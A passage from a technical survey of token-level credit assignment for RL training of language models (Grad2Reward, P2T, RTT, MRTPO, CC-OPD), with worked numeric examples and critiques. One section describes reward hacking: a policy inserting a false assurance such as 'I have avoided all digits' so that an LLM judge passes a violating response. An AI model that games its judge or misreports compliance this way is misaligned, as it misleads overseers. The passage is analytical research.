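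If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, with $\tau = 1$ and a reward of 1, their shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and their returns are 1, 0.33 and 0.09. The return plays the same role as the prefix in V-Rubrics. If one token received the entire reward, every token up to and including it would have a return of 1, and every later token would have a return of 0.

Grad2Reward calculates these shares only when the verdict is "true", so whether it can locate a violation depends on how the constraint is worded. Under the criterion "uses no digits", the verdict for response B is "false", and its digits receive no penalty of their own. If the criterion were "uses digits" with a negative weight, the verdict would be "true" and the penalty could fall on the digits.

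Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets. Grad2Reward beat GRPO in all 12 comparisons, whichever of two external graders scored the outputs. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the smallest model scored 44.5 with Grad2Reward and 39.5 with GRPO, and the largest scored 51.1 and 47.8. On the two medical datasets, GRPO needed 1.7 to 1.9 times as many training steps as Grad2Reward to reach the same performance.

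In another test, two versions replaced the inner product with the size of the gradient, which ignores whether a token made the verdict more or less likely. The paper concludes that these versions also beat GRPO, but its GRPO row lists the untrained model's scores. With the GRPO scores from the main experiment, the averages over the four datasets are 41.7 for GRPO, 41.3 and 41.9 for the two size-based versions, and 44.6 for Grad2Reward. Spreading the reward by the size of the gradient therefore gave no clear benefit over uniform credit.

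### Attributing a reward model's score

P2T (Process-to-Token), from October 2026, applies a similar calculation to a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, call it training-free because it turns an existing reward model's scores into token rewards without training another model. They define a token's influence as the drop in the step's score $R_s$ when a padding token, which carries almost no meaning, replaces it. Testing every token separately would be slow, so they estimate all the influences with one backward pass:

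$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i}R_s\cdot(e_i - e_{\text{pad}})$$

The token's reward is the score of its step plus a bonus proportional to its share of the total influence in that step:

$$r_i = R_s\left(1+\eta\,\frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}\right)$$

With the default $\eta = 0.5$, a token with all the influence gets 1.5 times the step's score. In a 50-token step where all tokens have equal influence, each gets 1.01 times the score. If the score is negative, the bonus becomes an extra penalty. P2T adds this reward to the GRPO advantage for the final answer.

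Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.0% accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks with GRPO, 50.6% after adding the step scores, and 53.8% with P2T. Token-level credit accounts for the last 3.2 points, a surprisingly large gain for such a small change to most tokens' rewards. P2T also improved on GRPO in all 40 combinations of model and benchmark in the main experiments, which covered mathematics and visual questions. A separate experiment included code.

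The claim that P2T needs three to four times fewer training steps than GRPO comes from one model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. It is based on when P2T passed GRPO's best accuracy. GRPO did not have the step scores in that comparison, so token-level credit may account for only part of the speed-up. Each P2T step also requires extra computation to run the reward model and calculate its gradients.

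P2T ignores the sign of $I_i$, so a phrase that lowers the score of a good step still earns a bonus. Using the sign reduced accuracy to 52.6%, which also casts doubt on how precisely the scores measure influence. If the estimates were accurate, the sign should help, as it apparently did in Grad2Reward. Wu, Tan and colleagues suggest that an imbalance between positive and negative terms may have caused the drop.

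Accuracy also depended on the replacement token. It was 51.4% with an embedding of zeros, the implicit reference point in Grad2Reward, and 50.3% with the end-of-response token, slightly worse than giving every token in a step the same reward.

### Should training follow the judge's evidence?

These methods assume that the tokens that led to a verdict are the ones to reward or penalise. When a judge quotes text to support its verdict, that text may not even have led to the verdict, because the judge can decide for other reasons and then find a sentence that fits.

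In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare pairs of summaries and changed only irrelevant labels, such as whether a language model had written a summary. Both the verdicts and the explanations shifted with the labels. The judges were much more stable when they had to record evidence for each criterion, with quotations, before scoring.

Even then, the verdict may not follow from the evidence. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied one-sided verdicts on claims with evidence on both sides. When judges listed the evidence first, they usually wrote down the counterevidence but still ruled against it. Two open-weight judges did so less often, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37.

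Researchers could test a quotation by deleting it from the response and running the judge again. If the verdict stays the same, the quotation may be irrelevant, or the response may contain more evidence of the same kind.

Gradients come from the calculation that produced the verdict, so they cannot be an explanation invented afterwards. But they describe only the effect of small changes to the embeddings and become uninformative when the judge is confident. If the judge chooses between two verdicts and assigns probability $p$ to one, the gradient of that verdict's log-probability is proportional to $1-p$. At 99.9% confidence, that factor is 500 times smaller than at 50%. The scores $b_t$ then approach zero and, at a fixed temperature, Grad2Reward's shares become nearly equal, so credit may be least precise when the judge is most confident.

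Repeated evidence causes a similar problem. If a response contains digits in five places, replacing one of them does not change the verdict, so each digit can appear to have little influence.

Xie and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on 664 rubric items. The judge and the annotators agreed on whether the solution contained an item in 89.3% of cases. When both named a step, they named the same one 80.7% of the time. If the two kinds of disagreement were independent, about 72% of items would match on both. When the judge repeated a judgement, it named the same step 99.7% of the time, so asking it again would rarely correct its mistakes.

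Locating evidence may be easier when the candidates are separate items, such as citations. *EG-GRPO* (2026), a method for training search agents, uses a judge to identify the first citation that supports a claim. In a human check of 67 claims, the judge was 94% accurate.

When the judge's verdict is wrong, accurate attribution can do more harm than uniform credit. Suppose response B contains digits but says "I have avoided all digits," and the judge passes it. Uniform credit rewards every token equally, but accurate attribution gives the largest reward to the false assurance, because it led the judge to pass the response. He and colleagues found that policies do learn such tricks. A wrong criterion has the same effect. The V-Rubrics judge never receives the image, so if the rubric misdescribes it, the judge can quote a true sentence as evidence of an error.

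Imperfect judges can still be useful on average. With the much smaller Qwen3-4B as the judge, SRaR's average accuracy fell from 72.53% to 71.00%, still above the 68.96% for RaR with the stronger judge. P2T's accuracy varied more with the choice of reward model, from 50.0% to 53.8% across the three that Wu, Tan and colleagues tried. Neither experiment isolates the effect of wrong verdicts. That would require deliberately reversing some verdicts and comparing uniform with token-level credit.

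A judge's verdict and evidence may be correct but identify only the visible violation, not its cause. V-Rubrics and Grad2Reward pass credit back to all the preceding text, which includes any earlier cause but also many harmless words. SRaR and P2T add their rewards only within the step that the judge or reward model scores, so an earlier step that led to the mistake gets no extra blame.

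## Turning relevance scores into token advantages

Combining relevance scores with the verifier's verdicts requires choosing how closely the reward or penalty should follow relevance. RTT adds a token-level term to the usual response-level advantage, while MRTPO multiplies each constraint's advantage by a separate weight for each token.

Suppose a ten-token response breaks its only constraint and has a response-level advantage of −1. One token determines the verdict and has a relevance score of 0.91, while the other nine score 0.01 each.

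### Adding a term

RTT calls its version of GRPO *RTT-GRPO*. It computes the advantages as follows:

1. Multiply each token's relevance by +1 if the response satisfies the constraint and by −1 if it does not. In the example, this gives −0.91 for the deciding token and −0.01 for each of the others.
2. Standardise these values within the response. Their mean is −0.1 and their standard deviation is 0.27, so they become −3 and +0.33.
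3. Average the standardised values over all the constraints in the rubric.
4. Add half of this average to the response-level advantage.

If $z_{k,t}$ is the standardised value of token $t$ for constraint $k$, and $A_{\text{res}}$ is the response-level advantage, then

$$A_t = A_{\text{res}} + \beta\,\frac{z_{1,t}+\dots+z_{n,t}}{n}, \qquad \beta = 0.5$$

The deciding token's advantage is −1 − 1.5 = −2.5, and each other token's is −1 + 0.17 = −0.83. The average over the response is still −1 because standardised values sum to zero.

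The deciding token would also get −3 if the scores were 1 and 0, or 0.6 and 0.5, because standardisation removes the size of the gap between them. The result instead depends on how rare the relevant tokens are. A single relevant token among 400 would get about −20, and each of the others +0.05.

Irrelevant tokens receive the opposite sign from the verdict. This hardly matters when the response-level advantage is large, but the token term remains when that advantage is zero. If every response in a group breaks the constraint, GRPO and GDPO provide no signal, but RTT still gives the deciding token −1.5 because the +1 or −1 in step 1 is the verdict itself, not a comparison with the rest of the group. The term therefore also stays active when every response succeeds. It then rewards the deciding tokens and slightly penalises the text around them, even though nothing is wrong with that text.

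### Multiplying by a weight

MRTPO starts from GDPO's separately normalised advantage for each constraint, $A_k$. If $d_{k,t}$ is the relevance score and $\bar d_k$ its average over the response, the weight is

$$w_{k,t} = (1-b) + b\,\frac{d_{k,t}}{\bar d_k}, \qquad b = 0.5$$

In the example, the average relevance is 0.1, so the deciding token's weight is 0.5 + 0.5 × 9.1 = 5.05 and each other token's weight is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The ten weights average 1. With a constraint advantage of −1, the token advantages are −5.05 for the deciding token and −0.55 for each of the others. MRTPO then sums the weighted advantages of all the constraints at each token and rescales the sums over the batch, as GDPO does.

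Since no weight can fall below 0.5, a token that replay wrongly scores as irrelevant keeps half of its credit. This limits the harm from missed causes, such as the bike that led to "ride". The weights are also always positive, so a single constraint never rewards some tokens of a response and penalises others. If all the responses in a group have the same verdict, $A_k$ is zero and the weights have no effect.

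*CoRT* also multiplies, but it applies one set of bounded weights to the combined GRPO advantage instead of weighting each constraint separately. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a multiplicative design for general preference training. It uses a reward model's gradients to estimate whether making each written token more likely would raise the reward. In good responses it gives larger weights to tokens that appear to help, and in bad responses to tokens that appear to hurt. MRTPO uses the same weights for rewards and penalties, because its distance does not show whether the written token was a good choice.

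### The warm-up and the cap

MRTPO reaches full strength gradually, with $b$ rising from 0 to 0.5 along a smooth curve over the first ten training steps. Its value is about 0.05 after two steps and 0.25 after five. The instruction-following runs last 300 steps, so the warm-up covers about 3% of training.

A separate cap applies throughout. MRTPO splits each token's advantage into the uniform GDPO part $S$ and the reallocated part $R_t$, which is what the weights add or remove. It then compares their sizes over all the tokens in the batch:

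$$s = \min\left(1,\ \sqrt{\frac{\text{sum of } S^2 \text{ over all tokens}}{\text{sum of } R_t^2 \text{ over all tokens}}}\right)$$

The final advantage is $S + sR_t$. If the batch contained only the ten-token response, $R_t$ would be −4.05 for the deciding token and +0.45 for each of the others. The sums would then be 10 and 18.2, which gives $s = 0.74$. This scaling lowers the deciding token's weight from 5.05 to 4 and raises the weight of each other token from 0.55 to 0.67.

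| Method | Deciding token | Each other token |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform credit | −1 | −1 |
| RTT | −2.50 | −0.83 |
| MRTPO before the cap | −5.05 | −0.55 |
| MRTPO after the cap | −4.00 | −0.67 |

The cap matters more in long responses. If one token out of 400 held all the relevance, its weight would be 200.5 without the cap and about 21 with it, assuming the rest of the batch looked similar. Zhai and colleagues describe the cap as a limit on each token, but their formula limits only the average over the batch. The deciding token in the example exceeds that limit even after the cap, because its reallocated part is three times its uniform part.

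*SHAPE* (2026), a method for reasoning tasks, warns that scaling a noisy response-level reward token by token often amplifies variance. MRTPO's cap limits this effect by keeping the average squared advantage to at most twice its value under uniform credit. In the example, the average is 2.8 before the cap and exactly 2 after.

The capped reallocation, −3 and +0.33, is the same as RTT's standardised term. This is not a coincidence. If $z_t$ is a token's standardised relevance, MRTPO's weight before the cap can also be written as

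$$w_t = 1 + b\,\frac{\text{standard deviation of relevance}}{\text{mean relevance}}\;z_t$$

Both methods therefore distribute credit in proportion to the same quantity. RTT applies this weighting at a fixed strength, while MRTPO applies it more strongly when relevance is concentrated on a few tokens than when it is spread evenly.

### Several constraints in one response

Response D in the bank example uses digits, has an unfriendly tone and ends with the correct phrase. Suppose it has 40 tokens, of which four are digits and five belong to the closing phrase, and that the relevance scores match RTT's labels perfectly. The table compares the resulting advantages. GRPO and RTT use the satisfaction-rate reward, and the MRTPO column omits the cap and the final rescaling.

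| Part of response D | GRPO | RTT | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | −1.41 | −1.98 | −2.15 | −6.94 |
| Closing phrase | −1.41 | −0.92 | −2.15 | +0.37 |
| Everything else | −1.41 | −1.42 | −2.15 | −1.94 |

RTT reduces the penalty on the correct closing phrase but does not turn it into a reward. With all-or-nothing reward, the phrase's advantage would be −0.08, which is close to zero. MRTPO gives the phrase a small positive advantage because it moves half of the penalty for digits off the phrase and multiplies the phrase's own reward by 4.5.

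The gap widens with longer rubrics. RTT divides its token term by the number of constraints but leaves the response-level advantage at full size, so with seven constraints each one contributes a seventh of its standardised value. MRTPO adds the constraints together and divides by the standard deviation of the total. If the verdicts were independent, that standard deviation would grow with the square root of the number of constraints, and each of the seven would keep about 38% of its value, compared with 14% under RTT.

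### Normalising across responses or within one

In ordinary GRPO each response has one reward, so rewards can only be compared between responses. Token-level rewards for a rubric vary by response, token and constraint, so a token's standardised value depends on which rewards are pooled. *Rubrics to Tokens* calls the choice of which rewards to pool the *group partitioning problem* and tests two solutions. *Inter-sample* normalisation pools the tokens of all the responses to a prompt, separately for each constraint. *Intra-sample* normalisation, which RTT adopts, pools only the tokens of one response.

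The argument against inter-sample normalisation is that long responses contribute more tokens and therefore dominate the statistics. If response $i$ has $T_i$ tokens with an average reward of $\bar r_i$, and the group has $N$ tokens in total, the pooled mean is

$$\mu = \frac{T_1\bar r_1 + T_2\bar r_2 + \dots + T_G\bar r_G}{N}$$

Suppose a 50-token response fails to keep a friendly tone and a 450-token response succeeds. Tone is a global constraint, so every token is relevant, and each token gets a reward of −1 in the short response and +1 in the long one. The pooled mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so each token's advantage is −3 in the short response and +0.33 in the long one. If the two responses were equally long, the advantages would be −1 and +1.

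The paper concludes that pooling "systematically suppresses" the signal from shorter responses. Its derivation supports only the weaker claim that the other responses almost entirely determine how a very short response is standardised. In this example, pooling makes the short response's signal three times stronger. Length does distort the values, but it can either strengthen or weaken the signal.

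Intra-sample normalisation removes this length distortion, but it also loses the useful comparison between responses on each constraint. The tone rewards are the same for every token within a response, so they all become zero, and only the response-level term can train the policy to be friendly.

In the experiments, intra-sample normalisation gave higher per-prompt accuracy than inter-sample normalisation in 11 of 12 comparisons, across three models and four benchmarks. The average gain was 1.8 points, and on IFBench it was 3.7 points for both Qwen models. The exception was Llama3.2-3B-Instruct on MulDimIF, which scored 68.6% with intra-sample normalisation and 69.4% with inter-sample.

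Averaged over the same 12 cases, RTT with inter-sample normalisation did no better than all-or-nothing reward with no token term. It was worse on average for the two Qwen models and better for Llama. Finding the relevant tokens was therefore not enough, since the same relevance scores improved results under one normalisation but not the other.

*Rubrics to Tokens* acknowledges that other ways of dividing the rewards remain untested. MRTPO in effect uses one of them, standardising the verdicts across responses, so that each response counts once regardless of length, and scaling relevance within each response. This avoids the length problem and still compares responses on each constraint.

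### How strongly should credit follow relevance?

RTT and MRTPO both use a strength of 0.5, but the values are not comparable because RTT multiplies an added term by 0.5, while MRTPO uses it as the share of each advantage that follows relevance. A strength of 0 in MRTPO would give ordinary GDPO.

*Rubrics to Tokens* tested $\beta$ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and an all-or-nothing reward, and averaged the scores on IFEval, IFBench and MulDimIF. The average was highest at 0.5 and declined gradually above it, but every non-zero setting was competitive with or better than the baseline. In the main results, per-prompt accuracy on these benchmarks averages 65.6% with $\beta = 0.5$ and 63.4% without the token term. The paper attributes the decline to the token signal only comparing tokens within one response, so that when it dominates, training over-corrects individual tokens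 at the expense of the response as a whole.

Zhai and colleagues tested three settings of $b$ on instruction following with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and on database queries with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The instruction-following average includes the three columns shown and per-constraint accuracy on IFEval and IFBench.

| $b$ | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF | Instruction average | Database average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
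| 0.25 | 81.6 | 35.8 | 53.7 | 59.3 | 73.6 |
| 0.5 | 82.2 | 38.6 | 52.8 | 60.6 | 73.4 |
| 0.75 | 82.5 | 36.1 | 55.0 | 60.1 | 72.8 |

The 0.5 setting has the highest instruction average only because of IFBench, where this model's score varies by about two points between random seeds. GDPO averages 59.8 on the same five measures in the main experiments, above MRTPO at 0.25 and only slightly below MRTPO at 0.75. On database queries, all three settings beat GDPO's 71.6 by more than a point, although the test used one seed. These results suggest that the database gain does not depend on careful tuning, but they are too noisy to identify the best setting for instructions. Zhai and colleagues kept 0.5 for every task and note that tuning it for each task might improve the results.

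### When relevance is nearly even

*Rubrics to Tokens* claims that standardising scores within a response ends up "naturally neutralizing" text that is uniformly relevant or irrelevant. This is true if the scores are exactly equal, because every score then equals the mean and every token gets zero, but a classifier rarely produces such scores. Suppose the scores for a satisfied constraint alternate between 0.001 and 0.003. Their mean is 0.002 and their standard deviation is 0.001, so the tokens get −1 and +1, the same values they would get if the scores alternated between 0 and 1.

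The paper's formula has no minimum for the standard deviation, and the paper describes no threshold below which RTT ignores a constraint. The constant that software usually adds to avoid dividing by zero would be too small to help. At 0.000001, for example, it would be a thousand times smaller than the standard deviation here. A constant of 0.01 would be a simple and effective safeguard, because it would reduce the noise to ±0.09 while leaving the deciding token in the earlier example at −2.89.

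The problem matters because evenly relevant text is common under RTT's labelling rules. The table shows how the 12 verdicts in the bank example fall into these categories.

| Constraint and outcome | Correct labels | Correct token term | Verdicts in the bank example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global, satisfied or violated | All 1 | Zero | 4 |
| Local requirement, satisfied | Mixed | Reward for the required text | 3 |
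| Local requirement, unmet | All 0 | Zero | 1 |
| Local prohibition, violated | Mixed | Penalty for the offending text | 2 |
| Local prohibition, respected | All 0 | Zero | 2 |

For seven of the 12 verdicts, the correct token term is zero. All three of response A's terms should be zero, because it avoids digits, has a friendly tone and lacks the closing phrase. If each term contained independent noise, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.58, and half of that is 0.29. Under the satisfaction rate, A's response-level advantage is zero, so this noise would be its entire training signal.

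Noise in the relevance scores can do harm. In one of RTT's control experiments, random numbers between 0 and 1 replaced the classifier's scores, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 70.4% per-prompt accuracy on IFEval, compared with 83.0% with no token term. The two were equal on IFBench. A real classifier's small variations are probably less harmful, because they may contain some information. If a response starts with "Answer:" instead of "My Answer:", the wrong opening may score slightly higher than the rest, and amplifying the difference would correctly direct more of the penalty at the opening. The paper doesn't report how large or how random these variations are.

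MRTPO divides by the mean score, so small differences between scores affect the weights less when all the scores are high than when they are all low. Scores alternating between 0.991 and 0.993 would give weights within 0.001 of 1, but scores alternating between 0.001 and 0.003 would give weights of 0.75 and 1.25. Distances that low occur when the policy ignores a constraint.

*ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) analyses a similar problem in models trained with LoRA, which keeps the original model fixed and trains only a small addition to it. The addition changes the model's predictions very little, so a score based on that change is close to zero for every token. Adding a constant larger than the scores makes the weights uniform, while adding a negligible one lets tiny differences determine them. In an experiment on mathematics problems, three weighting schemes based on the model's predictions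 concentrated credit as much as if it were shared equally among only 5% to 7% of the tokens. When the model gave its single most likely answer, uniform credit led to 62.0% accuracy, against 52.0% to 60.0% for the three schemes. The experiment used one seed, and some of the concentration may reflect real differences between tokens, since a model assigns low probability to few of the tokens it generates. The problem with constants applies to any method that divides by a quantity that can approach zero.

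### What weighting does to the average update

Giving every token equal credit produces the right update on average. Token-level methods change the weight of each position in that average, and the information used to set the weights determines whether the update keeps its direction.

Suppose the policy chooses between two equally likely words, X and Y, in a response that is already going well. The average advantage is +0.6 if it writes X and +0.4 if it writes Y. As in the earlier example of noise, the parameter for this choice has a gradient of +0.5 for X and −0.5 for Y. The average update is then

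$$\tfrac12(0.5)(0.6\,w_X) + \tfrac12(-0.5)(0.4\,w_Y) = 0.15\,w_X - 0.10\,w_Y$$

| Weight if X | Weight if Y | Average update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.05, towards X |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | +0.075, towards X |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.075, towards Y |

If the weight depends only on the prompt and the text before this position, it is the same for X and Y. It can then change the size of the update but not reverse it, and the update for a choice that does not affect the reward still averages zero. If the weight depends on which word the policy writes, or on later text, it can differ between X and Y and push the policy towards the worse word. It can also create a preference when both words are equally good. For example, with weights of 0.5 and 1.5 and an average advantage of +0.6 after either word, the update would be −0.15 instead of zero.

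Even weights that depend only on earlier text can change the overall direction of training, because all positions share the model's parameters. Giving one position five times the weight of another changes which improvements take priority when they conflict.

An average weight of 1 does not prevent these effects. It preserves the total credit but not the gradient's scale. *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which uses the same formula as MRTPO with a different measure of relevance, argues that the fixed average preserves the gradient's scale and only redistributes credit. But if the ten tokens in the first example had orthogonal gradients of equal length, weights of 5.05 and 0.55 would make the combined gradient 68% longer than uniform weights would.

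**MRTPO** comes closest to simple rescaling. Its distance compares the policy's predictions before the next token is known, so it depends only on the prompt and the preceding text. But MRTPO then divides the distance by its average over the whole response, which includes everything the policy writes later. Suppose the distance at the choice between X and Y is 0.5. If X leads to prose with an average distance of 0.02 and Y to a list with an average of 0.06, the weight there is 13 with X and 4.7 with Y. Dividing by an average from earlier batches would remove this dependence, though the weights would no longer average exactly 1 in each response. The cap and the final rescaling also depend on the sampled text, but they use a whole batch, so any one response has less influence on them.

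*CoRT* uses the probability of the written token, so its weights depend directly on which token the policy chose. They also depend on later text, because *CoRT* normalises them over the response. A token can therefore get more or less weight than its alternatives for reasons unrelated to the reward. The bounds on the weights limit this effect, and much of it might be correctable. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) examines the average weighted gradient at a fixed point in the text for a different kind of weight, based on probability ratios. This average is a finite sum over the vocabulary, so it is practical to compute. For *CoRT*, the two replayed distributions contain the contrast for every possible next token, so training could subtract the corresponding average before multiplying by the advantage. The normalisation over the response would still need a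 separate correction.

RTT leaves the response-level term unchanged, so that term has the same average update as in GRPO. The token term adds a second update with a different objective. The classifier scores the token the policy wrote, and the mean and standard deviation depend on the whole response. The verdict also has no baseline, so the token term remains active even when the choice of token can no longer affect the verdict. If a response must mention savings accounts and has already done so, a second mention doesn't change the verdict, but the token term rewards it if the classifier marks it as relevant. The bias is usually sensible, towards required text and away from forbidden text, but here it favours repetition.

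A biased update can still be useful. Lafuente-Mercado argues that token weighting introduces some bias to reduce variance, and that only experiments can determine whether the tradeoff is worthwhile.

### A comparison with reward shaping

There is a way to give feedback throughout a response without changing which policies are best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that one can add a reward at each step equal to the change in a *potential*, a number assigned to each state. In text generation, a state is the prompt and the text so far. If $\Phi_t$ is the potential after token $t$, then without discounting of later rewards the added reward is

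$$F_t = \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}$$

When these rewards are added up, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving the last potential minus the first. The first is the same for all responses to a prompt. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds that the last potential must be zero in tasks of finite length, and that the guarantee then holds even if the potential is a poor guide. Because the first potential is shared and the last is zero, the total reward of each response changes by the same constant, so the ranking of the responses stays the same.

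In the story that must not contain "ride", the probability of complying fell from 95% to 60%, then to 20% and then to 0. Using that probability as the potential adds rewards of −0.35, −0.40 and −0.20, which sum to −0.95. A story that complies gets a verdict of 1 and the same total adjustment of −0.95, which leaves 0.05.

Training then credits each token with the sum of its own reward and all later rewards. For token $t$, this sum is the verdict minus $\Phi_{t-1}$. Shaping subtracts a baseline that depends only on the preceding text, so it leaves the average update unchanged. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) applies shaping to conversations by rewarding turns that raise the potential and giving the last turn the remainder of the final reward.

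*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* states that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes during training, but *Length Value Model* (2026) cautions that it no longer applies directly if training updates the potential together with the policy. For any one response, the terms still cancel as long as the software uses the same version of the potential throughout.

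*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) instead divides a reward model's score among parts of the response using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. The shares still sum to the original score, and the paper proves that the best policies remain the same.

Neither RTT nor MRTPO has such a guarantee. MRTPO preserves a response's total advantage, but this is not enough, because it applies each token's share directly to that token's gradient and does not pass later rewards back to earlier tokens. RTT's token term is not a difference of potentials, and Ng and colleagues also proved that other kinds of added reward can make a worse policy optimal unless the task has special properties. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes. RTT's term sums to zero over each response, so it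 does not reward length itself, but it can still reward the second mention of savings accounts.

The two methods differ most clearly when the policy already satisfies every constraint. All of MRTPO's advantages are then zero, so the policy stops changing. RTT's response-level advantages are also zero, but its token term keeps making the required text more likely and the surrounding text less likely.

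## Token rewards from a teacher model with each constraint removed

RTT and MRTPO need a verifier because a relevance score doesn't show whether a token helped or hurt. *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CC-OPD, which trains the policy without a verifier. Like replay, CC-OPD rescores each response under leave-one-out prompts, but it uses a second model to do so and makes the changes in that model's probabilities part of the reward.

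### On-policy distillation

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the older, off-policy form, the teacher writes the text and the student learns to predict it. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, describe the drawback: the student only practises continuing the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, including its mistakes. In *on-policy distillation* the student writes the response and a fixed teacher scores it. If $\pi$ is the student and $P_T$ the teacher, the reward for token $y_t$ is

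$$r_t^{\text{OPD}} = \log P_T(y_t\mid q,\,y_{<t}) - \log\pi(y_t\mid q,\,y_{<t})$$

A token with probability 0.2 under the student and 0.6 under the teacher gets a reward of log 3 ≈ 1.10. If the probabilities are reversed, it gets −1.10. The student's average reward over its possible choices at a position is never above zero and is zero only when the two models make identical predictions, so the student does best by copying the teacher.

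Each token has its own reward, so the student learns more from one response than it would from a single score. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud et al., 2026) cites work by the company Thinking Machines in which distillation matched a policy trained by reinforcement learning in 7 to 10 times fewer steps. It also cites evidence that distillation works only if the student and teacher reason in similar ways and the teacher has something new to teach.

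With a long rubric, the teacher's probability for a token reflects all the constraints at once, so the effect of any one constraint becomes hard to detect. Zheng and colleagues call this *constraint dilution*.

### How CC-OPD computes the reward

For each response, the teacher computes the probability of every written token under the full prompt $q$ and under each leave-one-out prompt $q_{-k}$. The *shift* for constraint $k$ is the difference in log-probability:

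$$\delta_{k,t} = \log P_T(y_t\mid q,\,y_{<t}) - \log P_T(y_t\mid q_{-k},\,y_{<t})$$

CC-OPD adds the shifts for all $n$ constraints, clips the sum to between −5 and +5, doubles it, and adds it to the distillation reward:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{OPD}} + 2\,\text{clip}(\delta_{1,t}+\dots+\delta_{n,t},\,-5,\,5)$$

The table applies this to the bank example with invented probabilities. It assumes that only the constraint in brackets affects the token.

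| Token | Student | Teacher, full prompt | Teacher, constraint removed | Distillation reward | Shift | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "interest" (after "Compound") | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 (any) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Call" in response C | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.05 (closing phrase) | +0.59 | +2.89 | +6.37 |
| End of response A | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.80 (closing phrase) | −1.61 | −2.30 | −6.21 |
| "5" in response B | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.60 (no digits) | −5.70 | −6.40, clipped to −5 | −15.70 |

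The end of response A gets a large penalty for the missing phrase, although no verifier has checked for it. For "Call", the shift contributes nearly ten times as much as plain distillation.

Clipping matters because the shifts can be very large. In one example from the paper, the prompt requires the phrase "Hardware Components", and this constraint raises the log-probability of "Hardware" by 11.25, making the word about 77,000 times likelier. In another, the response lacks a required table. The largest shift for that constraint is −21.3, on "These", the first word of the last paragraph, presumably because the teacher assigns a high probability to the table starting there.

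Summing the shifts hides which constraint caused each one. If one constraint contributes +2 at a token and another contributes −2, the token gets only the plain distillation reward. CC-OPD also appears to use each token's reward directly as its advantage, without passing later rewards back to earlier tokens. The earlier mention of a bike would then be penalised for a later "ride" only if the ban also changed the teacher's prediction at "bike".

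### The teacher supplies the sign

In CC-OPD, the teacher's probabilities determine whether training raises or lowers a token's probability, and how strongly. So CC-OPD, unlike GRPO and MRTPO, provides a signal even when every response in a group breaks the same constraint.

The disadvantage is that the teacher can reward a violation when its predictions are wrong. Suppose a prompt forbids the word "ride", but mentioning the word raises the teacher's probability of using it from 1% to 2%. The shift is +0.69, so CC-OPD adds 1.39 to the reward for the forbidden word. MRTPO could find the same token from the same change in predictions, but the verifier would still make the reward negative.

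One of the paper's examples contains a milder case. The constraint requires a postscript that starts with "P.S.", and the student writes "Postscript:" instead. The shift is −6.65 on "Post", which is a sensible penalty, but +8.96 on "script", which completes the wrong word. Zheng and colleagues present this as a success in locating the error, and it is, but only one of the two signs is correct. If no other constraint affected these tokens, clipping would make the two shifts equal and opposite. The reward on "script" probably does little harm, since a student that has written "Post" is already very likely to continue that way.

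The objection that replay may pick out interchangeable wording applies here too, and it is more serious because the shift is itself a reward.

### Why remove one constraint instead of testing it alone?

The obvious alternative is to give the teacher one constraint at a time and compare its predictions with those for a prompt without any. Zheng and colleagues reject this because the effect of a constraint can depend on which others are present. With two constraints, let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the changes in a token's log-probability that each causes alone, and let $m$ be the extra change when both are present. The three ways of measuring the total effect then give:

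- **Testing each alone:** $a_1 + a_2$
- **Removing both at once:** $a_1 + a_2 + m$
- **Removing one at a time:** $(a_1 + m) + (a_2 + m) = a_1 + a_2 + 2m$

In general, removing constraints one at a time counts an interaction among $k$ constraints $k$ times, removing them all at once counts it once, and testing each constraint alone ignores it. Two invented cases show these differences.

| Word and constraints | Probability with neither | With either one | With both | Each alone | Both removed | One at a time |
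|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "SAVINGS" (write in capitals; mention savings) | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.50 | +4.61 | +6.21 | +7.82 |
| "five" (use no digits; write numbers in words) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | +4.39 | +2.20 | 0 |

Leave-one-out prompts favour words that depend on several constraints together, which is useful when the goal is to satisfy all of them. As in replay, they miss words that either constraint alone would produce. The student can still learn such words, such as "five", from the plain distillation reward.

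The experiments support this choice, though the margin over removing everything at once is small. For a student with 1.5 billion parameters, Zheng and colleagues compared four ways of computing the shift, and report the average per-prompt accuracy over seven benchmarks:

| Method | Average |
|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 47.6 |
| Each constraint alone | 48.7 |
| All constraints removed at once | 50.5 |
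| Random subsets removed | 50.5 |
| One constraint removed at a time | 51.4 |

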